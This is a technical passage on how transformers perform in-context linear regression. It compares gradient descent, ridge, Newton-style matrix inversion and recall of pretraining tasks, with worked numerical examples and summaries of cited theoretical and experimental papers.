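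Gradient descent does converge to ridge if the error it descends includes the penalty. Each step then also shrinks the current weights a little:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηXᵀ(Xw − y).

The factor after k steps is s/(s + λ) × [1 − (1 − η(s + λ))ᵏ], and the term in square brackets approaches one if η is small enough. For the worked prompt with η = 0.2 and λ = 1:

| Steps | Plain, s = 4 | Plain, s = 1 | With penalty, s = 4 | With penalty, s = 1 |
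|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.488 | 0.800 | 0.392 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.492 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The first row is the same for both methods because the penalty's gradient is zero at w = 0. We therefore cannot tell whether a one-layer network that starts from zero is descending the penalised error or the plain one. After eight steps, the prediction for the query (1, 1) is within 0.01 of the ridge prediction of 2.1.

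### How many layers ridge needs

An attention layer can include the penalty in more than one way. Hastie's invented examples would turn the construction by von Oswald and colleagues into gradient descent on the penalised error, but the prompt would have to include them as extra tokens. Bai and colleagues instead give each token spare coordinates that hold a current weight vector w. For each example, the layer computes the error wᵀxⱼ − yⱼ as a dot product and uses it to weight xⱼ in the sum over examples. Their attention sets negative scores to zero, so this step takes two heads, one for positive errors and one for negative errors. No layer needs more than three heads. A final layer outputs wᵀx_q.

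They prove how many layers suffice for this to come within ε of the ridge prediction:

L = ⌈2κ ln(M/ε)⌉ + 1, with κ = (s_max + λ)/(s_min + λ).

Here M is the maximum allowed input length times the maximum allowed length of the ridge weights, and the brackets mean rounding up. The same network works for every prompt whose eigenvalues lie between s_min and s_max and whose ridge weights are within the allowed length.

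For the worked prompt, κ = 2.5 and M ≈ 3.35, so the formula gives 31 layers for an accuracy of 0.01. Eight steps and a read-out layer are enough, so the bound is far from tight. Its dependence on κ is more informative. With eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, λ = 1 and the same ratio M/ε, the formula gives 1,164 layers, compared with over 116,000 without a penalty. Greater accuracy adds comparatively few layers, about 4.6κ for each further decimal digit.

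Noise makes the task easier for a network that uses gradient descent, because the larger ridge penalty λ limits the condition number κ. For Gaussian data with a fixed noise level, Bai and colleagues show that a transformer can come within ε of the lowest possible expected error with a number of layers that grows only with log(1/ε), provided the prompt is not too short. Without noise, and with about as many examples as dimensions, plain gradient descent would need far more layers than the 12 or 16 in the transformers that Garg and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues trained. On such prompts, those transformers must either make some error or use a faster method.

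### What a causal mask changes

Most of these constructions let every example attend to every other, which a causal mask prevents. In a single layer, the mask does not affect the prediction for the query, which comes after all the examples. With more layers, the mask stops the construction by von Oswald and colleagues from performing gradient descent on the whole prompt, because the error stored in each example token depends only on the examples up to that point.

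As more such layers are stacked, all with the same sufficiently small step size, the prediction converges to that of a learner that goes through the examples once, changing its weights just enough to fit each one in turn. Suppose w = (3, −1), so the input (1, 0) has the answer 3 and the input (1, 1) has the answer 2. For the query (2, 1), least squares predicts 5 in either order, but the masked network's prediction converges to 4.5 if (1, 0) comes first and 7 if (1, 1) comes first.

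Some forms of gradient descent are still possible with the mask. In the construction by Bai and colleagues, the examples stay unchanged and each token keeps its own weight vector, so every token can run gradient descent on all the examples before it. They note that their constructions extend to causal transformers that predict at every position. The two constructions make the same predictions without a mask but different ones with it, so testing whether a causal model's predictions depend on the order of the examples could help distinguish them.

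A causal mask also reverses the direction of copying, because a token can't attend to later tokens. In the two-layer network of von Oswald and colleagues, attention copied each answer into the input token before it. With the mask, attention has to copy each input into the answer token after it.

### Using the same layer twice

Ahn and colleagues also prove that in deeper linear networks, if each layer changes only the answers, L layers perform L preconditioned steps of gradient descent. When the inputs have covariance Σ and the weight vectors have covariance Σ⁻¹, they show that preconditioners proportional to Σ⁻¹ can bring the gradient of the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. This makes such preconditioners plausible end points of training but doesn't prove that they minimize the loss.

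Ott studies the case where all layers must share the same weights. For two layers, two dimensions and noiseless standard Gaussian data, the best preconditioner is a multiple of the identity for up to 14 examples. With 15 or more, it also includes a rotation, which can be clockwise or counterclockwise, so the network moves at an angle to the gradient.

A prompt with eigenvalues 4 and 1 shows how a rotation can help. Two plain steps with η = 0.4 leave 36 per cent of each component unexplained, and no other shared step size does better in both directions. If η is replaced by the matrix with rows (0.4, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.4), the first step turns the remaining error into a direction that the second step removes completely, so two identical steps reach the least-squares solution. Separate layers could also reach it with step sizes 0.25 and 1. When layers share weights, the rotation partly makes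 up for not being able to choose a different step size for each layer, although a fixed matrix cannot suit the eigenvalues of every prompt this well.

In Ott's numerical experiments, the rotation also appeared in larger networks. In six dimensions, it required 39 examples with two layers and 15 with four. The finding may not extend much further. Ott's preliminary checks suggest that the rotation disappears when the layers can change the inputs as well as the answers. It was also no stronger in ALBERT, a language model whose layers share their weights, than in BERT, a similar model whose layers do not.

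## Computing the matrix inverse across layers

Gradient descent approaches the ridge weights without computing the inverse of XᵀX + λI. A network that had this inverse could multiply it by Xᵀy to get the ridge weights directly, but computing the inverse requires division. With one example in one dimension, the ridge weight is xy/(x² + λ). For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), every entry of the inverse has ac − b² in its denominator.

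Linear attention layers only multiply and add, so their output is a polynomial in the numbers in the prompt. No polynomial equals xy/(x² + λ), the ridge regression weight for a single scalar example, at every x, because this expression shrinks towards zero as x grows, while a non-constant polynomial grows without limit. A transformer therefore has to approximate the inverse by repeated multiplication or use some other part of the network to divide.

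### Adding one example at a time

Each example adds a term xᵢxᵢᵀ to XᵀX. The Sherman–Morrison formula, published in 1950, shows how such an addition changes an inverse:

(A + uvᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹uvᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + vᵀA⁻¹u).

The denominator is a single number, so the formula replaces matrix inversion with ordinary division. For ridge regression, start with M = I/λ, the inverse of λI, and update it for each example:

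M ← M − (Mxᵢ)(Mxᵢ)ᵀ / (1 + xᵢᵀMxᵢ).

In the worked prompt, with λ = 1, M starts as the identity. The first input, (2, 0), gives the denominator 1 + 4 = 5, and the first diagonal entry falls from 1 to 1 − 4/5 = 1/5. The second input, (0, 1), gives the denominator 2, and the second entry falls from 1 to 1/2. Multiplying the resulting diagonal matrix by Xᵀy = (8, 1) gives the ridge weights (1.6, 0.5).

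After each example, M is the exact inverse for the prompt so far. This would suit a model that has to predict after every example.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer can compute the ridge prediction from one example, which takes a single update of I/λ. The number of layers does not depend on d, but the width grows with d² because a token has to hold the matrix. They build the update from four operations, each taking one layer: copying numbers from an earlier token to a later one, multiplying matrices stored in a token, dividing by a stored number, and applying a linear map.

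For n examples, Akyürek and colleagues suggest stacking n groups of such layers. Their best network had 16 layers for prompts of 40 pairs, so it cannot have run this construction on long prompts. It could only have used a related method that processes several examples in one update. They present the theorem as a bound on the size a network needs to implement the algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it.

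### Squaring the error with each update

The iterative Newton method, which Günther Schulz published in 1933, finds an inverse without dividing. Suppose m is a rough guess at 1/a. The update

m ← 2m − am²

turns the relative error 1 − am into (1 − am)², so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. For a matrix A the update is M ← 2M − MAM, which turns I − AM into its square. It converges to the inverse if M starts as a small enough positive multiple of the identity.

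For the worked prompt, A = XᵀX + λI is diagonal with entries 5 and 2. Starting from M = 0.2I, the first entry is already correct and only the second changes:

| Newton updates | Second entry of M | Prediction for (1, 1) | Equivalent gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.435 | 2.035 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.492 | 2.092 | 8 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 2.1 | – |

The last column gives the number of gradient descent steps on the penalised error, with η = 0.2, that produce exactly the same weights as the Newton updates. After k gradient steps, a fraction (1 − ηa)ᵏ of each component remains unfitted, where a is the corresponding eigenvalue of A. Each Newton update doubles the exponent.

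This doubling matters most when the eigenvalues are far apart. In the earlier example, with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 and λ = 1, gradient descent starting from M = I/101 takes 1,375 steps to bring every component within a millionth of its ridge value. The Newton method takes 11 updates from the same start. Six more decimal digits take another 1,375 gradient steps but only one more Newton update. Without the penalty, the first six digits take about 138,000 gradient steps or 18 Newton updates, so the penalty helps the Newton method much less than it helps gradient descent.

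Newton's method generally takes on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) updates, where κ is the condition number and ε is the accuracy, while gradient descent takes on the order of κ log(1/ε).

### One update per layer

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, show how one layer can perform a Newton update without storing M in any token. Each example token holds xⱼ and the product Mxⱼ. If A = XᵀX, then

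MAMxⱼ = Σᵢ (Mxᵢ)(xᵢ · Mxⱼ).

The right-hand side is a linear attention sum in which Mxⱼ is the query, xᵢ the key and Mxᵢ the value. The layer subtracts this sum from 2Mxⱼ to complete the update in every token at once. Because M is stored jointly across the examples' tokens, the width only needs to grow in proportion to d.

The first three layers set M to a small multiple of XᵀX, each update takes one layer, and the last five layers compute the prediction, so k updates take k + 8 layers. Starting from XᵀX instead of the identity keeps M at zero in the unsampled directions, and the prediction converges to the minimum-norm least squares prediction.

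For ridge regression, the sum would also have to include λM²xⱼ, which the tokens do not supply. Adding Hastie's invented examples would supply this term but require d extra tokens.

*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that extends to ridge more directly. The prompt contains copies of the identity matrix alongside the data, so the network can form XᵀX + λI and invert it. The network uses plain linear attention with two heads per layer and width 4d + 3. For a symmetric matrix like this one, each update takes one layer, and T updates plus the read-out take T + 3 layers. Inverting a general square matrix takes two layers per update, compared with 13 in an earlier construction from 2023.

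These proofs show only that such a network could be built. The proof by Fu and colleagues also assumes attention without a causal mask and with negative scores set to zero, whereas the network they trained used a causal mask and softmax attention.

### How fast trained layers converge

Fu and colleagues trained a network with the architecture and settings of Garg and colleagues: 12 layers, 20 dimensions and up to 40 noiseless examples. They then froze the network and fitted a new linear read-out to each layer to get a prediction from each. For every layer, they looked for the number of Newton updates, or of gradient steps, that produced errors most similar to that layer's. They measured similarity as the cosine between the two lists of errors across all prompt lengths.

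The weight vectors implied by the first two layers had almost no similarity to those of any method. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton updates. After that, the network and the Newton method were both close to least squares. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each successive layer grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

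The final similarity was high for both methods, 0.991 for Newton and 0.957 for gradient descent, as expected since both converge to least squares. The evidence for a Newton-like method is the steady rate of about three updates per layer.

Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with inputs whose variance was 100 in half the directions and 1 in the others, choosing new random directions for each prompt. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to converge, while the last layers matched about 21 Newton updates, as they had for evenly spread inputs. A fixed preconditioner could not have achieved this, because the directions that need rescaling differ from prompt to prompt.

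The network that Garg and colleagues trained only on evenly spread inputs stopped improving early when given skewed ones, so speed on badly conditioned prompts seems to depend on including such prompts in training. Fu and colleagues report further evidence from noisy regression, but most of their results are for noiseless prompts, where λ is zero and the matrix to invert is XᵀX.

Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope, and not that it runs Newton's method in particular. For squared error, the curvature is given by XᵀX. BFGS, which builds an estimate of the inverse from successive gradients, also progressed at a steady rate relative to the layers. The conjugate gradient method and limited-memory BFGS were slower than the network.

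The trained layers cannot be following the construction step by step either, since they advance by about three updates per layer and the construction performs only one. Part of the difference may arise because training can adjust each layer to the eigenvalues of typical prompts, whereas the Newton method uses the same coefficients, 2 and −1, for every matrix.

Among 12-layer networks with one head, those of width 32 and 64 matched least squares in 20 dimensions, and narrower ones did not. A symmetric 20 × 20 matrix has 210 independent entries, far more than 64, so these networks are unlikely to store a whole inverse in one token, as the Sherman–Morrison construction does, but they have room to spread it across the examples.

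Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps only a fixed-size memory of it. The ten-layer LSTM had about the same error as five Newton updates, which is far from convergence. Predictions read from its first layer were as accurate as those read from its last, so the layers did not act as successive steps. The LSTM's errors most resembled those of online gradient descent, which takes one step per example, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that an LSTM has to learn this way because it cannot go back to earlier examples, whereas every attention layer can read the whole prompt again.

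The limited precision of transformers is evidence against an exact Newton method. If a Newton update reaches a relative error of 10⁻⁴, the next two reach 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. But Fu and colleagues found that the last layers of the network they studied reduced the error more slowly than the middle ones, which they attribute to the small reward for reducing an already tiny error.

Liu and colleagues found that their transformers' squared error stalled near 10⁻⁸ even with 64 layers, and they infer that such models do not learn standard numerical algorithms like gradient descent. Their argument applies even more strongly to Newton's method, which should need very few extra layers to reach machine precision. The two sets of results are compatible if the layers approximate second-order updates and the errors in that approximation limit the final accuracy.

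### Gradient descent at the same rate

The comparison by Fu and colleagues rules out plain gradient descent, but GD++, the variant that also changes the inputs in every layer, can be much faster. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that, with suitable parameters, the number of layers GD++ needs to approximate the least-squares prediction is on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε), the same as for Newton's method.

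The speed comes from the change that each layer makes to the eigenvalues of XᵀX, from s to s(1 − γs)². Suppose every layer uses γ = 1/(3s_max), where s_max is the largest eigenvalue at that layer. For the worked prompt, whose eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the ratio between them then changes as follows:

4 → 2.12 → 1.32 → 1.05 → 1.002.

Once the ratio is close to one, each layer roughly squares its remaining difference from one. When all eigenvalues are equal, a single gradient step of the right size gives the least-squares solution.

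Fu and colleagues acknowledge this result in a footnote and say it supports their claim, since GD++ implicitly approximates the inverse. Much of the disagreement is about what to call the algorithm, because in both descriptions the layers use the current prompt's XᵀX to correct the gradient. The experiments are inconsistent with gradient descent that uses fixed inputs and a fixed preconditioner.

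In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) looked for the algorithm in the trained weights. They trained linear transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression. For regression, the visible blocks are the prompt inputs, their answers and the query, and the missing block is the query's answer. The matrices had a condition number of about 1,000, and half of them contained a little noise.

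Removing all but one of the eight heads in each layer hardly changed the error. The products of the remaining weight matrices were nearly diagonal, and three numbers described each layer. Written out for regression with a single answer per example, the layer performs

xⱼ ← xⱼ − (η/s_max) XᵀXxⱼ
yⱼ ← yⱼ − (η/s_max) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ)

on the examples. It changes the query and its answer in the same way, but with another step size, γ, in place of η. Lutz and colleagues identify this rule with GD++, although GD++ has one step size for inputs and another for answers, whereas here the examples have one and the query another. Lutz and colleagues ran the extracted rule beside the trained network, and at every layer the mean squared difference between the two sets of numbers was below 0.0006. The same rule appeared when each head could read only part of the data. When they restricted the rank of the attention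 matrices, the layers applied the rule to what looked like random projections of the inputs.

This is stronger evidence about training than a match in predictions, and it extends to networks whose layers have separate weights, for which von Oswald and colleagues had relied mainly on predictions. Lutz and colleagues still object to calling the rule gradient descent, because nothing in training refers to a weight vector that the network could be optimizing. They call the rule EAGLE and describe it as a Newton-like loop that evens out the data, combined with direct prediction of the missing entries.

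They also prove that the rule converges at second order for η = 1/3 and γ = 1, but the proof does not cover the values training settled near, η = 1 and γ = 1.9.

The trained weights also contain a fixed estimate of s_max, based on the largest value typical of a training batch. If the inputs are three times as large as that estimate allows for, the largest eigenvalue is nine times the estimate. With η = 1, the first layer then multiplies the example inputs along the corresponding eigenvector by −8 instead of by a number between 0 and 1. This would make a linear transformer fail on unfamiliar input scales even though its update rule is a sound numerical method.

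Giannou and colleagues trained linear transformers with one to six layers on ten-dimensional problems with 50 examples. Their predictions fell between those of the Newton method and those of a third-order variant,

M ← M(3I − 3AM + (AM)²),

which cubes the error instead of squaring it. Giannou and colleagues explain this by counting multiplications. A linear attention layer multiplies three quantities taken from its input, so two layers can produce powers of A up to the ninth. Two Newton updates reach the seventh power, and two third-order updates reach the seventeenth. In practice, more than four layers brought no significant improvement, which they attribute to the difficulty of training deep linear transformers.

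When Giannou and colleagues moved one coordinate of the query beyond the range common in training, the predictions stopped following a straight line, and they concluded that the model had not learned the underlying linear function. A missing mask may explain this. They describe their attention layers as having no mask, so a large query could distort the sums that the network computes from the examples. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that if the attention sums leave out the query token, any linear transformer's prediction is exactly linear in the query, however large the query is.

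### Dividing with layer normalisation

Standard transformers also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and then divides them by their standard deviation. Akyürek and colleagues use layer normalisation for the division in the Sherman–Morrison update.

To divide a by a positive number V, a network can put the four numbers (V, a, −a, −V) into a token. Their mean is zero. If a is much smaller than V, their standard deviation is close to V/√2, and normalisation turns the second coordinate into approximately √2 · a/V. If a equals V, the result is 1 instead of 1.41. The network must therefore shrink a before the division and enlarge the result afterwards, which requires some very small weights and some very large ones.

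*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, from July 2026, applies this method to problems with one input variable and an intercept. The least-squares prediction for a query u is then

ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and answers, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the answers. The inverse has become a single division by V. (Ridge with an unpenalised intercept would divide by V + λ/n instead.)

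A linear-attention network with two layers, two heads and width 4 is enough. The first layer subtracts the averages, and the second computes C and V and divides. This construction is approximate because the sums include the query along with the examples, which slightly changes the averages. In November 2026, Hagiwara made it exact by masking the query.

Both papers also describe ten training runs of a network of this size, with 50 examples per prompt. Hagiwara tested whether a network divides by V as the construction does by comparing 1/V with the reciprocal of the standard deviation in the second layer's normalisation over 1,000 new prompts. A correlation near one means the normalisation could be doing the division. The errors in the table are squared differences from the least-squares prediction.

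| | July, query unmasked | November, query masked |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a correlation above 0.9 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Errors of those runs | 0.00072 and 0.00105 | 0.000058 and 0.000109 |
| Lowest error in any run | 0.00063, correlation 0.51 | 0.000058, correlation 0.97 |
| An accurate run with a weak correlation | 0.00074, correlation 0.10 | 0.000095, correlation 0.35 |

Training can therefore produce a network that divides using normalisation, but it usually did not. Several networks predicted well without doing this, including the most accurate one in July.

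Even the best November run only partly matched the construction. The query token alone provides the prediction in the construction, but in the trained network it provided the slope of the line, and the 50 example tokens corrected the line's height. Both contributions contained unnecessary terms that cancelled in the sum. Hagiwara attributes this to the many ways in which linear attention can represent the same function.

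A regression analysis of the network's output recovered the terms of the least-squares formula almost perfectly, but any accurate network would pass that test.

Two training conditions favoured the closed form. The target was the least-squares prediction instead of a noisy answer, and a penalty on some of the weights encouraged simple solutions. But the prompts made division mostly unnecessary. With 50 standard Gaussian inputs, V usually lies between 0.8 and 1.2, where a short polynomial comes close to 1/V. At V = 0.8, for example, 1 + (1 − V) + (1 − V)² is 1.24, while the exact value is 1.25.

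Gradient descent relies on the same fact. In Hagiwara's comparison, four steps with the best step size gave an error of 0.000061, almost the same as the best trained network. Hagiwara argues that two layers are too few for four steps, so a small network may learn the closed form because it has too few layers for gradient descent, and a larger network might not learn it. Prompts with a wide range of input variances would be a better test, because division would still work on them but a polynomial fitted near V = 1 would fail.

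## Ridge or recall of training tasks

Most of the experiments so far used a new random weight vector for every training prompt. Suppose instead that the experimenter draws M weight vectors w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᴹ⁾ once, from the usual Gaussian distribution, and generates every training prompt from one of these pretraining tasks. Only the inputs and the noise are new each time. Ridge regression is then no longer the predictor with the lowest training loss.

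The best prediction is still the posterior mean, but the prior is now a list of M equally likely vectors. By Bayes' rule, the weights to use for the query are

ŵ = Σₖ pₖw⁽ᵏ⁾, with pₖ = exp(−‖y − Xw⁽ᵏ⁾‖²/2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−‖y − Xw⁽ˡ⁾‖²/2σ²).

This rule compares the prompt with every vector on the list and averages the vectors, giving the most weight to those that fit best. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) call it the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator (dMMSE) in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. To use it, a network must store the list in its trained weights and recall the entries that fit the prompt.

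Suppose there are two pretraining tasks, (2, −1) and (1, 2), and the noise has variance 1. For a prompt from the first task with inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1) and answers 4 and −1, dMMSE recovers the weights to within 0.01, while ridge with λ = 1 gives (1.6, −0.5). The answers in the worked prompt, 4 and 1, exactly fit (2, 1), a vector that is not among the pretraining tasks, so the correct answer for the query (1, 1) is 3.

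| Prompt | Ridge, λ = 1 | dMMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Each example once | 2.1 | 1.76 |
| Each example ten times | 2.86 | 1.01 |

With more examples, ridge gets closer to the correct answer and dMMSE gets further from it. The vector (2, −1) fits the examples slightly better than (1, 2), so with a long prompt dMMSE settles on (2, −1), although neither vector is right.

### The task diversity threshold

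Training favors recall for any finite number of training tasks, M, but Raventós and colleagues found that networks learn it only when M is small enough. Their problems had 8 dimensions, up to 16 examples and noise of variance 0.25, so the right λ for new tasks was 0.25. The main network used GPT-2's architecture with 8 layers, width 128 and 2 heads, and trained on 128 million prompts regardless of M.

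With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the network's error matched that of dMMSE. The error was as low as possible on new prompts from those tasks but much higher than ridge's on new tasks. With more pretraining tasks, the network approached ridge much faster than dMMSE did. It then predicted better than dMMSE on new tasks but worse on the pretraining tasks, so it did not reach the lowest possible training loss.

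Too little training could explain this, so Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts per task. With 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks (1,024 to 16,384), the extra training moved the network's predictions away from ridge. With 2¹⁵ tasks (32,768) or more, it moved them closer to ridge, even on prompts from the pretraining tasks. Raventós and colleagues call the point where this effect reverses, between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, the task diversity threshold, though the network starts to resemble ridge at far fewer tasks.

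They also tested weight vectors halfway between two pretraining tasks, rescaled to a typical length. With 32 pretraining tasks, the network did as badly on these as dMMSE. With 1,024 tasks, it did better than dMMSE but worse than ridge. With 32,768, it matched ridge.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network does well on new tasks because it stores the list of training tasks imprecisely. They replaced each point in dMMSE's prior with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the cloud width that gave the best predictions on new tasks. The network still did better than this blurred dMMSE, so this kind of blurring does not account for its success.

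The threshold depends on the network and the problem:

| Change | Task diversity threshold |
|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay | Lower, but with less accurate predictions |
| Smaller network (4 layers, width 64) | Between 2¹¹ and 2¹² |
| More layers or width in the smaller network | Higher |
| More width in the main network | Unchanged |
| 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, in a 12-layer network | About 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ |
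| Eight times as much training of the smaller network | Unchanged |

Weight decay pulls the weights θ towards zero during training, much as the ridge penalty pulls w towards zero within a prompt. The threshold only doubles when d doubles, even though the number of vectors needed to cover all directions evenly grows exponentially with d. With 2²⁰ tasks, about a million, the network stayed close to ridge in all the dimensions tested, while dMMSE moved further from ridge as d grew.

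The longest runs covered about a billion prompts. With up to 1,024 tasks, the smaller network first approached ridge and then moved away. The turning point came about 40 per cent later with each doubling of M. Networks trained on more than 1,024 tasks kept approaching ridge to the end of the run, although they would have turned back before then if this trend had continued.

Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because the network departs from dMMSE, the predictor that Bayesian inference gives when the prior is the set of pretraining tasks. The network behaves as if its prior were the Gaussian distribution that produced the tasks, although it was trained on only a finite sample from that distribution. When they drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution instead, networks trained above the threshold approached the best predictor for that distribution, so a built-in preference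 for ridge cannot be the whole explanation.

### How many tasks one attention layer needs

Most mathematical results on the number of training tasks concern a single layer of linear attention, which at its best takes one preconditioned gradient step. Such a layer cannot implement dMMSE, so the theory covers the narrower question of how many tasks training must include before the learned step works on new ones.

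Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, study a layer that predicts

ŷ = x_qᵀ Γ Xᵀy / n,

where Γ is a trained d × d matrix. Each of T tasks supplies one training prompt. They bound the gap between the layer's expected error and the error of the best possible Γ. One part of the bound shrinks exponentially as training proceeds. The other is proportional to D·log(T)/T, where D is an effective dimension that counts the entries of Γ but largely leaves out those for directions in which the inputs hardly vary.

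D is never larger than d², the number of entries in Γ. It reaches this maximum when the inputs are evenly spread, and the number of tasks needed then grows roughly as d². If the variance of the inputs halves from each direction to the next, the bound does not depend on d. The bound is also much tighter than an earlier one by Bai and colleagues, which grows with the number of model parameters.

Wu and colleagues also compare the best Γ with optimally tuned ridge. The two errors are of the same order if the signal in the answers is not much stronger than the noise and test prompts are about as long as training prompts. If the lengths differ, the layer can do much worse than ridge. For example, if the input variance in direction i is 1/i² and test prompts are a hundredth as long as training prompts, the layer's error is ten times that of ridge, up to constant factors.

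The theorem's condition on the noise excludes the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, in which the signal had 32 times the variance of the noise. A single gradient step performs much worse than ridge on such prompts, so the theorem does not explain how an 8-layer network comes close to ridge.

In these results, every training prompt has its own task. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2025), Lu, Letey and colleagues instead let k tasks recur across training prompts, as in the experiments. They derive the layer's error in the limit of large d, with k and the prompt length proportional to d and the number of training prompts proportional to d². Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with it.

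Their measure is the error on new tasks minus the error on pretraining tasks. With long prompts and plentiful training data, and inputs scaled so that the signal has variance 1, it approaches

(1 − k/d) · (1 + cσ²/(1 + σ²)) for k < d, and 0 for k > d,

where c compares the amount of training data with the prompt length. The gap closes when there are as many tasks as dimensions.

Without noise, the gap is 1 − k/d. The k training weight vectors span only k of the d directions, so the layer can ignore the others without raising its training loss. On average, a new weight vector has a fraction 1 − k/d of its squared length in those other directions, and the layer misses that part. Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, similarly explains that training must include enough tasks for the model to estimate their statistics correctly.

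For dMMSE, the number of tasks needed to close the gap grows exponentially with the dimension d. When Lu and colleagues trained transformers with two softmax attention layers in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions, the gap nearly vanished with slightly fewer than d tasks.

In 8 dimensions, this threshold would be 8 tasks, about 2,000 times lower than the one Raventós and colleagues found. The two thresholds measure different things. Lu and colleagues describe the layer with few tasks as memorizing, but it can't store individual tasks and learns only which directions they occupy. Its threshold is the number of tasks needed to cover every direction. The networks in the earlier experiments can store a list of tasks, and their threshold is the number of tasks at which more training no longer pushes them towards using that list.

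### Weighing simplicity against training loss

Neither theorem explains why a network that could learn dMMSE learns ridge instead. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that training favours strategies that are simple as well as accurate. They model a network's prediction as a weighted average of the dMMSE and ridge predictions. After t training steps, the weights p_recall and p_ridge satisfy

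log(p_recall/p_ridge) = γ t^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (K_recall^β − K_ridge^β).

ΔL is ridge's average loss on the pretraining tasks minus that of dMMSE. K is the complexity of a strategy, ideally measured as the length of the shortest program that carries it out. That length cannot be computed in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues compress the code and data for each strategy and use the size of the smallest file. The file for dMMSE includes the list of weight vectors, so it grows with M, while the file for ridge does not.

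Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the formula favours ridge. The loss term grows with t and eventually favours dMMSE. Having more tasks delays this change because it lengthens the list and reduces dMMSE's advantage in loss.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants α, β and γ to part of the data from 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks, and repeated the fit for many combinations of prompt length and dimension. For linear regression, the formula explained on average 97 per cent of the variance in the networks' predictions. The predicted weight on dMMSE also correlated at 0.99 with a direct measure of whether the network was closer to dMMSE or to ridge.

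The formula also captures how networks can drift from ridge to recall during training, as they did with 64 tasks in 8 dimensions. It implies that the time until recall takes over grows faster than M, and that recall may never take over in practice if ΔL is small enough. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed the faster growth in a simpler problem, in which the network predicts the next ball from one of M urns. The turning point that Raventós and colleagues measured grew more slowly than M, but it marks the start of the drift, while the formula predicts the halfway point. In the urn problem, networks with wider feed-forward layers switched to recall at higher numbers of tasks, and their fitted complexity penalty was lower.

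Wurgaft and colleagues say they refute the claim that a network above the threshold only moves closer to ridge. With 256 and 512 tasks, their networks moved closer to both ridge and dMMSE over 100,000 steps, but approached dMMSE faster. This is consistent with the original measurements, which covered only the distance to ridge, because that distance fell here too. Both distances can shrink if the network is becoming more accurate. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the distance to ridge to rise eventually for any number of tasks they examined, but they did not train long enough to see this at the higher numbers. They also used far fewer than 2¹⁴ tasks, so it remains open whether ridge-like behaviour is permanent with tens of thousands of tasks.

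With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped partway between ridge and dMMSE, although the formula predicts a complete change to recall. Lowering the learning rate during training brought them closer to the prediction, but not reliably. In linear regression, it helped when the learning rate took 500 steps to rise to its maximum but not when it took 5,000.

### Ridge as a stage on the way to recall

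Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain the same drift without fitting constants to training runs. They replace the transformer with kernel regression, a form of ridge regression that predicts the answer as a linear function of a fixed, very large set of features of the whole prompt. Training changes only the coefficients, so unlike a transformer, the model cannot learn new features.

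With enough training data, kernel regression approaches dMMSE, because dMMSE minimises the training loss. To find out what it learns on the way, Turnbull and Simon expand dMMSE into polynomials in the numbers of the prompt:

- The term of degree 1 applies the average of the pretraining tasks to the query.
- The main term of degree 3 is proportional to Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q), with a correction for that average.
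- Terms of degree 5, 7 and higher contain more of the answers, and their coefficients depend on the skewness, kurtosis and higher statistics of the pretraining tasks.

The common kernels they study learn these terms roughly in order of degree. The higher terms, which identify particular pretraining tasks, depend on statistics that are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they are absent from ridge. On long prompts, ridge is close to the term of degree 3 alone. Kernel regression therefore comes close to ridge once it has learned that term, and moves away as it learns the higher ones. Turnbull and Simon view a model that generalises to new tasks as one that has not finished fitting its training data.

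They confirmed this order with networks whose first layer was fixed at random values. In 4 dimensions, with 5 examples per prompt, the error on new tasks fell below dMMSE's after 10⁵ to 10⁶ training prompts. The error rose again after about 10⁷ prompts, as the network learned the terms of degree 5.

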